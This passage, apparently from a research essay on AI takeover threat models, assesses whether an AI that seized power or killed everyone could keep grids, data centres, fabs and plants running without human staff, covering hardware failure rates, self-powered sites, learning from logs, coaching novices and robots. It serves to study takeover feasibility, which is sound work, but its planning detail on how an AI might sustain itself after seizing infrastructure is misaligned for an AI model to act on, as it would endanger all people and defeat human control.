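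AI could run on older chips, though less efficiently. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, uses a process that needs no EUV machine. An H100 does about eight times as much of the arithmetic that AI systems rely on, so replacing one would take about eight V100s and more than three times the electricity. The V100 is also large, at 8 cm², so a fab would need a low defect density to make it. Whoever seized a fab and got poor yields would do better to make many small chips of an older design, if they had enough power to run them.

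The AI might also put off making any chips. If GPUs last as long as AI Impacts supposes, an AI that controlled existing data centres would have years to learn to run a fab. This greatly weakens the claim that losing the fab's staff would quickly defeat a seizer. But the fab's chemicals would spoil in the meantime, and its machines would need power and maintenance even while idle. After a 13-minute power cut in June 2019, a large memory-chip plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, needed about a month to return to normal, even with all its staff at work.

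## How long power grids and data centres run with few people

An AI that relied on existing chips could put off making new ones for years, but it would need a constant supply of electricity. AI Impacts expects that the grid would fail if an AI killed everyone. People who disagree often claim online that nuclear and hydroelectric plants would run by themselves for weeks or months. Nobody has tested either prediction, because nobody has ever left a large grid to run itself. The evidence is limited to engineers' estimates, the rules that plants follow, and a few cases in which small crews kept facilities running.

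### Balancing the grid

A grid stores very little electricity, so its power plants must produce almost exactly as much as customers are using. If they produce too little, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal level (60 hertz in North America). In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz before operators could disconnect enough customers, as Crump recounts in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (2022). It stayed below that level for a little over four minutes, and if it had stayed there for nine, many generators would have disconnected to protect themselves.

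Machines do the fastest part of running a power grid. A governor on each generator adjusts its output within seconds, and software at the control centre sends out new targets every few seconds. Devices called reclosers restore a line after a brief fault, according to Hackaday's *When The Grid Goes Dark* (2017).

Control room operators handle what the automatic systems don't anticipate. In Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*, a New York operations manager says operators watch tens of thousands of data points, which refresh every six seconds, and always have a plan for the next worst thing that could happen. Learning the software alone takes months. An unattended grid would probably survive its first small fault, but nobody would prepare it for the next one. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio shorted out on trees and a power plant disconnected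 from the grid. Faulty monitoring tools and poor communication at one company kept its staff from reacting in time, and much of the Northeast lost power, according to Hackaday's *The 2003 Northeast Blackout and the Harsh Lessons of Grid Failures* (2023).

### Power plants with nobody in them

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* estimated how long each kind of power plant would run if its staff vanished within a few hours. An engineer who had spent many months in power plant control rooms wrote the column, under the pen name SDStaff Una, to answer a reader's question about a zombie film. The figures are informed guesses from a time when coal supplied half of American electricity, compared with less than a fifth now.

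| Plant | Running time with nobody there, as estimated by SDStaff Una | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | 8 to 24 hours' worth in the bunkers, 45 to 60 days' worth in the pile outside |
| Gas, combined-cycle | 1 to 2 days | Little or none on site; pipelines hold their pressure for 1 to 3 days |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | About 500 days between refuellings |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Weeks or months of water behind the dam |
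| Solar | No estimate | None needed |

Coal plants do badly with few people because somebody has to push coal onto a conveyor with a bulldozer and respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Simpler gas turbines need much less attention. At a plant where Una had worked, they ran for three days at a time with almost no input, except that operators turned them down at night and up again in the morning. But the turbines would still stop when the pipeline lost pressure.

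The nuclear estimate comes from two plant operators asked by Una. Regulators can't confirm it because their rules forbid running a reactor unattended. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, requires a licensed senior operator in the control room of a running reactor, and a licensed operator at the controls, at all times. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) lists violations of these rules. In the shortest, all the operators at one plant stepped away from the controls for five to ten seconds. The longest lasted about 22 minutes. The notice mentions no damage, so reactors evidently tolerate short absences, but this is very weak evidence about an absence of a week.

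A reactor also depends on the grid around it, because if the grid loses power, the reactor has nowhere to send its electricity and will usually shut down. In 2003 the Bruce station in Canada, which had a full crew, avoided a shutdown. According to Hackaday, it disconnected from the grid and kept its reactors running at 60% power by diverting steam away from the turbines.

The claim about weeks or months is most plausible for hydroelectric plants. The trade magazine PES quotes a manager at Statkraft, Norway's state power company, saying that two of its plants "operate unmanned". Hydropower & Dams' *Low cost operations centre for eight small hydro plants in Canada* describes one remote centre that runs 48 generating units with no local operations staff.

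However, "unmanned" means only that nobody is normally in the building. Water Power Magazine's *Beyond automation* describes an engineering firm's study of six American plants on the Missouri river, each with five operators, and a regional control centre with five more. The study found that remote control could have cut these 35 operators to 12 and left none at the plants. But two controllers would still have had to watch the plants for most of the day, and maintenance workers would have spent at least 25 hours a week of overtime answering call-outs and doing the operators' other duties. The study therefore recommended keeping one or two operators at each plant.

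Statkraft also designed a one-megawatt plant in Sweden to keep running even if its outside connection fails. The plant still sends people alarms by text message and phone call, as Statkraft engineer Frid explains in *Smartplant Hydro* (2024). None of these companies has reported how long a plant would run if nobody answered. A new plant on a calm river might last for months, while another might stop in the first week because branches had blocked its intake. For nuclear plants, the claim goes well beyond even the two operators' guesses.

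Una expected scattered blackouts within four to six hours, and thought most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours. Individual plants could run longer, but each one that stopped would make it harder to balance the rest.

### An AI at the controls

Those estimates assume that nobody is operating the plants, but a capable AI might operate them remotely. Remote operation would help least at a coal plant, because the AI could respond to alarms but not drive the bulldozer. Halving the plant's output would make a full day's coal in the bunkers last only two days. Remote operation would help more at a dam or a reactor, where the water or fuel is already in place.

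The AI could also disconnect homes and factories and supply only its data centres, which use well under a tenth of American electricity. Hydroelectric plants supplied about 7% when Una wrote, so dams could in principle provide much of what the AI needed. But many dams are far from the data centres, and the lines between them would have to keep working.

A faction that kept some of the staff would have much more time. Una thought that operators with enough warning could split the grid into separate islands, so that one plant's failure would not bring down others, and turn off less important alarms. Coal plants could then run for 45 to 60 days on the coal in their piles, or for six months or more at reduced output. Nuclear plants might run for a year or more before they needed refuelling, which takes many specialists.

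### Repairs

Over a period of weeks, how long a power grid keeps running with few people depends mostly on the weather. Reclosers restore power automatically after a branch brushes against a line, but if a tree brings the line down, technicians have to clear the fault and then close a breaker by hand. Trees also grow towards the lines when nobody trims them. Nobody has measured how long power lines last without crews, and any single figure would be misleading because one ice storm could do more damage in a night than a calm summer does in three months.

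Machines need major overhauls over months and years. A large gas turbine usually needs work on its hottest parts after about 24,000 hours, or nearly three years of continuous running. Large transformers can last for decades, but utilities have recently had to wait two to four years for a new one. A seizer who supplied only a few data centres could instead take compatible transformers from abandoned substations. Moving them would still require a crew and special vehicles, because the largest weigh hundreds of tonnes.

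### Small crews during the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic gave the organisations that run power grids a reason to find out how few people they could manage with. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which balances the state's grid, asked for volunteers to live at its two control centres. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) reports that 37 people moved in on 23 March 2020 and stayed for about eight weeks. They were 31 grid operators, two managers, two people who looked after the buildings and two who prepared food. Staff at one centre worked the day shift and staff at the other worked the night shift.

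A few dozen people can therefore balance a grid that serves about 20 million. But they were all experienced, and other people staffed the state's power plants, local utilities and repair crews. Demand was also unusually low, which made some days easier but could push the voltage too high. An AI would face that problem on a much larger scale if most customers had gone.

Nuclear plants prepared to have their existing staff work longer hours. The NRC let them apply for 60-day exemptions from its limits on working hours if they kept to alternative limits, such as 16 hours in any 24 and 86 in a week, according to Utility Dive. Power Magazine reported that seven plants had received exemptions. Their requests covered operators, maintenance workers, chemists, firefighters and guards, which suggests that managers thought they couldn't do without any of these groups, even for two months.

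### Restarting a dead grid

Anyone who seized a power grid and let it collapse would need more people to restart it than to keep it running. Most power plants need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a total blackout, operators begin with a plant that can start alone, often a hydroelectric one. They use it to start others and reconnect customers a few at a time so that demand never exceeds supply. Crews at plants and substations may have to do some of the steps by hand, in the right order. Some of the Missouri River plants are among those used to begin a restart, and the study of their staffing assumed that an operator had to be able to reach them within an hour.

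Operators avoid restarting a grid from a total shutdown if they can. The 2003 blackout shut down more than 265 power plants, but a part of the grid in western New York that had been cut off from the rest kept supplying nearly 6,000 megawatts, which helped to restart the rest days later. According to Una, this part kept running only because people had isolated it in time.

The people restarting a grid also have to talk to one another, and *The consequences of large scale blackouts* points out that telecommunications depend entirely on electricity, whereas hospitals and transport can partly function without it. To organise a restart, an AI would need at least one data centre that was still running and a working connection to every plant and substation involved.

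### Keeping the chips running

A data centre's backup generators typically have enough diesel for a day or two. The data centre also needs cooling, because without it the chips overheat within minutes and switch themselves off. The pumps and fans run automatically, but people change the filters, treat the water and replace worn parts. There is little public evidence of how long a cooling system keeps working without this maintenance.

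Failures of computing parts are better documented. Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) attributes 78% of these failures to hardware. Larger clusters fail more often. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in less than half an hour. Five years is about 44,000 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 links, one per GPU, gives 26 minutes.

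These figures make the problem look worse than it would be for an AI that was only trying to survive. In training, thousands of chips work in step, so one failure can stop them all. After training, an AI can run as separate copies, and a failed chip would stop only the copy using it.

Software can also clear many faults by itself. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs. The GPUs reported error codes for ten of these, and for all ten Nvidia recommends restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the machine. But automatic retries got the work going again in only four of 12 attempted recoveries. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators took a machine out of use, which suggests that some machines need more than a reboot.

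*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. The average machine was available 99.5% of the time, but engineers were there to reboot machines and replace faulty GPUs. One memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring had prompted anyone to reset the GPU. The whole system went down eight times, never because of GPU errors. The causes included problems with the network, problems with the file system and a tornado that disturbed the power supply, so a seizer who prepared only for GPU errors would miss much of what can stop a data centre.

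According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported much more frequent problems, with hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Without those repairs, the losses would accumulate. The table shows what would be left if a fixed share of the surviving machines broke permanently each month. The 1% row allows for faults that a reboot would fix.

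| Permanent losses per month | Still working after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 79% | 55% |
| 2% | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | 5% |

AI Impacts puts a GPU's life at five to seven years, but a seizer might use one for longer. Cloud companies often plan to replace servers after about five or six years, partly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. A seizer who couldn't buy newer chips would keep the old ones until they broke. Nobody knows how long that would take for an H100, which has been on sale only since 2022.

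Even heavy losses might leave enough chips for a small AI population. Suppose an AI started with about 20 million chips, roughly the number that *How to Catch a GPU* counted, and could survive on 200,000. If it lost 5% of its remaining chips each month, it would have 200,000 left after about seven and a half years. If it lost 2%, that would take about 19 years. Chips kept switched off would probably last longer. But something would have to carry the working chips to the sites that still had power, and the calculation assumes that chips don't fail faster as they age.

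A Microsoft experiment is the closest thing to a test of a data centre without people. In 2018 the company sealed more than 800 servers in a steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen and sank it off the Orkney islands in Scotland. Nobody could touch the servers for two years, yet they failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into equipment both helped. The servers did not contain modern AI chips, which run much hotter, and they got their power from the shore. Still, the result suggests that a site designed to run without repairs could last much longer than an ordinary one whose staff had left.

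### A small site with its own power

An AI that had one such site with its own power wouldn't need to keep the grid running. It could ignore distant power lines and other people's power plants, and restarting after a failure would be far simpler.

An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so one megawatt could run about 700 of them. The Swedish plant that Frid describes produces one megawatt. Solar panels could too, but they average about a fifth of their maximum output, so the site would need about five megawatts of them, plus batteries for the night. National Geographic argued that a well-designed microgrid of this kind, with automatic controls, could keep supplying power with "little human control". Solar panels have few moving parts and can last for decades, but batteries and the electronics that convert the panels' current usually wear out sooner.

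Small nuclear reactors might eventually suit an AI better. A microreactor produces up to 20 megawatts, enough to power about 14,000 H100s. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a draft rule from 2026, would let companies apply to operate a microreactor remotely or autonomously, and Power Magazine reported that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. But no commercial microreactor was running anywhere when the draft came out, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules*.

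The existing American rule for advanced reactors is stricter. It recognises "self-reliant" designs, which Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* describes as meeting safety standards without relying on human action to limit an accident. The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* still requires these reactors to have licensed operators who monitor them continually and can promptly send out maintenance staff. The reactors may also need people to restart them after they shut down safely on their own.

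A small site is also more vulnerable to breakdowns, because it may depend on a single turbine, while a grid with a thousand power plants can lose one without much trouble. The AI could install duplicates of all important equipment before it seized power, and a site with enough of them might run for years without repairs, though nobody has tried this. A site that the AI had not prepared in this way might stop within days or weeks. And 700 chips would run perhaps a few dozen copies of a large model, which is very few to relearn the work of a whole industry.

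## Whether AI can learn plant work, and whose hands would do it

An AI that took over a plant without its staff would have to replace both their knowledge and their manual work. It could try to acquire the knowledge from the plant's sensor logs and maintenance records, recordings of people at work, interviews with staff before they left, and its own practice in a simulator or on the plant. How much it learned would depend largely on which of Harry Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge it lacked.

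### Asking the staff and reading the records

Relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but haven't, is the easiest kind for an AI to collect while the staff are still there. Companies tried to collect it long before language models existed. In the mid-1980s Campbell Soup was about to lose Aldo Cimino, an employee of more than 40 years who knew its can sterilisers better than anyone else. Specialists from Texas Instruments interviewed him for months and turned his answers into about 150 rules, which a computer used to diagnose faults.

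Few companies could spend months on every expert. After reading the maintenance records, a language model could interview a plant's whole workforce in the same week and ask specific questions, such as why the night shift had replaced the same pump twice in March. It would still miss anything it didn't ask about and the workers didn't think to mention. Employees who expected to lose their jobs as a result of the interview would also have a reason to leave things out. Some, like the machine operators Piore watched, would struggle to explain their work even if they wanted to.

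An AI can learn from a plant's sensor logs even if its operators won't talk. The control system typically stores thousands of measurements for years, along with the operators' adjustments, so an AI can learn what operators usually did when a reactor began to overheat. It can't learn why they did it if the reason depended on something no sensor measured. If an operator slowed a pump because it sounded wrong, the log records the change in speed but not the sound. The log may also contain the same misleading valve positions that confuse new operators at the console. And because good operators step in early, the log has few examples of what happens when nobody does.

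The best evidence that AI can extract unwritten practice from records comes from office work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant had learned from past chats how the most successful agents handled problems, and it used this to suggest replies. Agents who had it solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced gained about twice that, while the best gained very little. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after six. When the assistant was down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before its introduction, so they had learned something from it.

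The AI learned from the best customer service agents without their having to explain their methods, so AI might also be able to learn from people who can't explain theirs. But a chat transcript contains nearly everything the agent and the customer told each other, and it was soon clear whether the answer had worked. A plant's log leaves out most of what the crew saw, heard and discussed, and the result of a repair may take months to appear.

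### Recording skilled hands

An AI doesn't always need the human version of a bodily skill. A vibration sensor can often detect a worn bearing before an experienced worker hears it. But someone must first fit the sensor, and the AI needs data from enough failures to tell a failing bearing from one that is just noisy.

Manual work is harder to capture, but companies have begun filming it on a large scale to train robots. *RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 hours of video from head cameras that workers in 11 countries wore during their paid shifts, along with measurements of their hand positions. For *HubEgo-100K* (2026), 12,227 people strapped phones to their heads and filmed 10,124 hours of skilled work. *Zeva-Ego* (2026) describes a collection of 10,000 hours from real factories.

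The RoboCap video runs for ten thousand hours, about as long as one full-time employee works in five years. It covers 2,000 tasks, so each gets about five hours on average. The average HubEgo contributor filmed for about 50 minutes. That could be plenty for common movements such as tightening a screw, but it would be luck if anyone had filmed the job that a particular seizer needed, such as recoating the electrodes of one chlorine works.

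Cameras also don't measure how hard a worker presses, and the factory collection doesn't include hand positions. When Cotra and Lee debated robots, their moderator cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels. If he is right, more video would not solve the problem. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use laser scanners to make up for the weaknesses of cameras.

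Robots can already learn simple tasks from this sort of video. *EgoKit* (2026) reports a simulation in which a robot arm, using a skill learned from people's head-camera recordings, put a loaf of bread on a plate in 47 of 61 arrangements of the table.

*RoboCoach* (2026) suggests that choosing the right demonstrations can matter more than having a lot of them. A robot began with a 40% success rate at four household tasks, including making tea. After 150 more demonstrations spread evenly over the tasks, it succeeded 47.5% of the time. When an AI model instead guided what people demonstrated, the same number of additional demonstrations raised the rate to 84%. But this method requires someone who can do the task and is willing to demonstrate whatever the robot finds difficult. A seizer whose staff have left can reuse old recordings but can't ask for new ones. An 84% success rate is also much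 less useful in a power station than in a kitchen, because a robot that drops a turbine blade may destroy the only spare.

### Sharing a crew's judgement

Collins doubted that anyone could make collective knowledge explicit, because people get it by belonging to a group. Piore makes a similar point by comparing tacit knowledge to a language, which native speakers learn by using it with other people rather than by studying its grammar. The comparison seemed to count against machines when he presented it in 2019, but language models have since learned to write fluently from a vast record of human writing, without growing up in any community. It now gives some reason to think an AI could learn a crew's judgement from a large enough record of the crew. But most crews leave no such record, because nobody transcribes what they say to each other at the end of a shift.

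An AI that seized a plant wouldn't need all of this knowledge. A crew's sense of what it can safely attempt on a Sunday night depends on who would answer the phone if something went wrong, and those people may be gone after a seizure. The AI would have to form a new judgement, and the crew's old one might mislead it. If the AI made steel only for its own machines, it could also decide for itself which flaws were acceptable.

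Some collective skills exist only because people can't exchange information directly. Piore mentions research on construction workers in Qatar who had no common language, yet learned to move together on high scaffolding so that nobody fell. Robots controlled by one AI could send each other their positions.

### Practising in a simulator or on the plant

Reading doesn't seem to provide the judgement that people get from handling materials. In spring 2025 Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who had worked in manufacturing, asked leading models to plan how to machine a simple brass part. He reports in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* that most of them misread the part's shape. Even the best model's plan overlooked how a long, thin piece of metal bends and vibrates under a cutting tool. The test was small, and models have improved a great deal since. But Karvonen's explanation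 is that machinists learn such things in the workshop and seldom write them down, and that doesn't depend on which model he used.

An AI could learn the same way if it could afford the ruined parts, but a furnace costs far more than a piece of brass. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an AI needs 1,000 trials to learn to run a furnace, each trial takes eight hours, and one trial in 200 wrecks the furnace. Learning on the real furnace would take 11 months of nonstop trials, with less than a 1% chance of finishing without wrecking it. If practice in a simulator cut the real trials to 50, they would take 17 days, and the chance of finishing without wrecking the furnace would be about 78%.

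Simulated practice can also be much faster than real practice. In 2018 OpenAI trained an AI to turn a block in a robot hand's fingers, giving it about 100 years' worth of simulated practice in 50 hours of computing. The simulator was not accurate, so the researchers randomly varied its friction, weights and sizes until the AI could handle almost any hand, including the real one. The same method might help with a worn machine whose condition nobody knows exactly. But someone has to know which properties to vary, and an AI can't learn in simulation to deal with a fault that the simulator leaves out.

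The Japanese automation company Yokogawa has used this approach in a working chemical plant. Its AI learned in a simulator to control a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them, and then ran the real column for 35 days in early 2022. Operators had been adjusting the valves themselves because ordinary control software could not keep the product pure while making the most of waste heat from elsewhere. The AI kept the product within specification and used about 40% less steam than manual control. The plant's owner adopted it permanently in 2023, after about a year of trials, and Yokogawa said it kept working after a maintenance shutdown without retraining.

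The AI had therefore learned to do a job that experienced operators did by hand, and it did the job better than they did. A controller like this would probably keep working on the day after a seizure. But it ran only one column, and although it could open a valve, it could not replace one. The plant's staff had chosen its task, checked its results and looked after everything else.

AI agents can also learn on real equipment if their mistakes do little harm. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes agents that worked on live hardware and got a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, which studies materials using magnetic fields and radio waves, working to a precision of about one hertz. The laboratory deliberately chose problems within its own expertise, so its physicists were well placed to notice any mistakes. A seizer who had lost the experts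 would find such mistakes much harder to recognise.

### Copying what one AI has learned

If an AI learns to overhaul a turbine, its owner can copy the updated model, or just the notes it made, to every other machine that runs the same AI, whereas a human mechanic's colleagues each have to learn the job themselves. This is the biggest advantage an AI would have over human recruits, and it matters most for rare jobs. A gas turbine needs major work about once every three years, so one person at one plant gets little practice. An AI that maintained 1,000 similar turbines would see almost one overhaul a day.

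But an AI can only pool experience like this if it already works at many plants. If it seized a single power station without that experience, it would have to learn from faults as they occurred, as the old staff did. Copying also can't provide knowledge specific to one site, such as which equipment Ukraine changed at Zaporizhzhia without telling Russia. Copies also share mistakes. If an AI wrongly concluded that a certain noise was harmless, it could ruin the same bearing at every plant it ran, while a thousand mechanics would be unlikely to all make that error at the same time.

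### Coaching people who have never done the work

Until robots improve, an AI would need people to do physical work, but they might not need to be skilled. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman argues that firms such as TSMC and ASML struggle to expand quickly because trained workers are scarce, even though workers in general are not. He expects that if AI supplied the skill, people could do the physical work under its direction until there were enough robots. Cotra's workers with earpieces would do the same job, and researchers have begun to test how well such coaching works.

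Some of the best trials come from medicine. Scanning the heart with ultrasound is a bodily skill, because the operator has to slide and tilt the probe until the right view appears. In *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 38 doctors in training to use a portable scanner for two weeks, with or without AI that showed them which way to move the probe. Both groups used their scanners only about five times. When tested on a different scanner, those who had practised with the AI found five standard views in about 151 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for the others, and their pictures were better. The AI had therefore helped them learn a skill they could use without it.

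Novices can also do well while AI is guiding them. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, a novice with AI guidance and an expert each scanned the same 240 patients. Five cardiologists reached much the same conclusions from both sets of scans, without knowing who had done each one. Results were less impressive in rural and remote communities. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* found that health workers there with a day of laboratory training got usable images from 72% of attempts at one type of view and 55% at another. They did better from their eleventh scan onwards.

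These systems had a lot of data to learn from. The company that supplied the software in the Kumar trial had more than 50,000 heart scans labelled by specialists. Hearts are also much alike, and hospitals scan them every day. No similar collection of labelled examples exists for most repairs in a chemical plant.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, tested AI guidance in a cleanroom, a setting closer to a chip fab. Their headset system, APEX, watches someone work, compares each action with a written procedure and recordings of experts, and displays the next step. Novices tried to etch a wafer with plasma, coat one with a thin film and print a pattern on one. Those who had only the manual often did steps in the wrong order or failed to finish. With APEX, novices completed the etching about as productively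 as a typical experienced user, and the film they made had the right thickness on the first attempt. In tests of four serious mistakes, such as opening the chamber too early, APEX recognised the error an average of 96% of the time.

This is the most encouraging result for a seizer with unskilled workers, and the authors think such coaching could cut training from months or years to hours. But several of them work for a company in the field, and the equipment was in working order. A fab also needs people who can find out why a correct procedure has stopped producing good chips. APEX made a start on that sort of problem by helping researchers find the right settings for a new coating after two measurements. Trying every combination would have taken 12, though an experienced engineer probably wouldn't have tried them all either.

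Coaching worked much less well in a larger trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of practical biology tasks without a human teacher. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Only 5.2% of the AI group (four people) finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (five people). These numbers are too small to rule out a substantial effect either way. The AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate stages, and the best estimate across all tasks was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely.

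Written tests had made the models look far more useful. A researcher who worked on the trial points out for METR (2026) that one AI model had already outscored 94% of experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Watching someone do a task may have helped them more than reading a description of it.

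APEX and the ultrasound software monitored the work continuously and alerted users when something was wrong, whereas the biology students had to notice a problem themselves, describe it or upload a picture, and ask the AI the right question. Newcomers are bad at this because they don't know what is relevant. Coaching by an AI that monitors the work may therefore be much more effective than the biology trial suggests, and newer models would probably do better too. But the biology tasks also took days or weeks, so a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. The cleanroom result may be too optimistic for slow processes with delayed results like these, such as recoating an electrode.

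Good coaching also takes more than correct instructions. In *DigitalCoach* (2026), which tested coaching in the use of software, learners' scores rose by 55 percentage points with human coaches and by 32 with AI models, though the comparison is rough because the two groups started at different levels. Learners gained more when the coach checked what had gone wrong than when the coach simply told them what to do. The AI coach in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes over part of the control of a racing drone, then steps back as the pilot improves. In a study of 33 people, its pupils learned more than those of earlier AI coaches. An AI could get work done just by giving orders, but its workers would then be of little use whenever the connection failed.

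### Humanoid robots

An AI without human workers would need robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but most are arms fixed to the floor that repeat one job. Humanoid robots could in principle use the tools, ladders and crawl spaces already in plants, which were built for people.

Shipments of humanoid robots are rising fast. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that companies shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Other market researchers' counts for the same half range from about 19,100 (TechNode, 2026) to nearly 25,000 (IDC, cited in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). For the first nine months, DIGITIMES counts more than 38,000 in *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

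Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint puts manufacturing at 13% of shipments and warehouses at 5%, which comes to about 4,000 robots in six months. More than 60% went into entertainment, research or producing training data. TechNode reports a count in which "industrial and commercial" uses exceed 70%, but that label might include robots that greet customers or dance at shopping centres. DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

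A shipped robot may also stand idle. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics firm LinkerBot, who estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand are working. That is one businessman's guess, and the revenue of Agility Robotics is firmer evidence. The company has been selling humanoids for longer than most of its rivals, but in the first half of 2026 it took in $174,362 and sold no robots.

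The most detailed public account of how robots perform in a factory comes from the American company Figure, which has an interest in the result. Figure reported in late 2025 that its robots had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in a welding fixture. They worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays and ran for more than 1,250 hours. The forearm broke most often, because engineers had to fit so many motors and cables into a small space. The robots did useful work, but they did only one repetitive job and had people there to repair them.

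This supports both Cotra and Lee. A good controller could clearly get more out of existing robot bodies, as Cotra believes. But Lee worries about this kind of wear, and gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor fails. He also points out that impressive-looking dancing is easier for a robot than picking something up without crushing it. If robots can't repair each other's forearms, every plant that relies on them will stop running sooner.

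Cotra would extrapolate the growth in robot numbers if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough. Counterpoint expects shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026. From there, shipments would take 11 years to reach 100 million a year, about the number of robots Lee has in mind, if they doubled every year, or seven years if they tripled every year, as they roughly did in 2026. Few products keep growing that fast for so long. Most buyers so far have wanted robots for performances or research, so the market for robot workers has barely started.

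Companies' own plans are more modest. The logistics firm GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoid robots made by Apptronik over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Tesla started making humanoids in California in October 2026, and Elon Musk says customers could receive some in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026).

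### Lights-out factories

A "lights-out" factory needs so few people that it can run in the dark. The best-known is run by the Japanese company Fanuc, where robots have been building other robots since 2001. They reportedly made about 50 robots a day and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days. At a Philips plant in the Netherlands, 128 robots made electric razors, and the only people on the line were nine inspectors at the end.

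Fanuc's factory can run for 30 days without people, and its engineers worked hard to make it that long. They chose products that machines could assemble, arranged for identical parts to arrive in the right position, and came in afterwards to maintain the equipment. The factory also depends on outside firms for parts such as chips. Fanuc employs thousands of people, and although its robots build other robots, they are far from being able to maintain themselves.

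Even companies eager for more automation have found the last tasks hard to automate. Tesla tried to automate much of its Model 3 assembly, fell far behind schedule, and removed some of the machines. In 2018 Elon Musk called the excessive automation a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Fabs also still keep people to deal with faults. Lights-out factories are therefore good evidence that a plant can run without staff for days or weeks, but they are little help in judging how anyone who seized it would repair it.

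### Altered records and lost connections

An AI that arrived after the staff had left would depend heavily on their records. Departing staff could delete the logs, or change them in ways the AI might not notice. If someone had altered a furnace's recorded temperatures by 20 degrees, an AI that trusted them would run the furnace at the wrong temperature and ruin every batch. It could check the figures against other plants' records or the physics of the process, but some settings have no obvious correct value.

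Coaching also needs network connections that a faction may lose when it seizes a plant. APEX ran its language models in distant data centres, and Lin and colleagues hope to move them onto the headset, partly to make the system less dependent on the network. A faction could install its own computers inside the plant, but it would still need recordings of experts doing the job on that type of machine. It might get them from a sister plant, a vendor's training course or a company that had filmed its workers for another purpose.

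## What the evidence implies for takeover scenarios

### Where the historical cases mislead

In almost all the historical cases, the seizer was a state that had its own experts or could hire them. Egypt recruited pilots from abroad, Rosatom sent engineers who ran similar reactors at home, and Tupolev could draw on a large aircraft industry. An AI that had killed everyone would have nobody to recruit. The losses were also local, so the rest of the world went on making pumps and radar sets while Venezuela looked for engineers and the FAA trained controllers. No government has ever had to cope with losing everyone in the world who knew a trade, let alone every trade at once. An isolated AI would therefore find recovery harder than these cases suggest.

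In other ways, the historical cases overstate how hard a takeover would be for an AI. None of the new operators could read all of a plant's maintenance records in a day, or copy a mechanic once he had learned a repair. Most of them took over first and learned afterwards, whereas an AI might already have worked in the plant for years. They also had to keep serving customers, while an AI could cut most customers off and run only what it needed.

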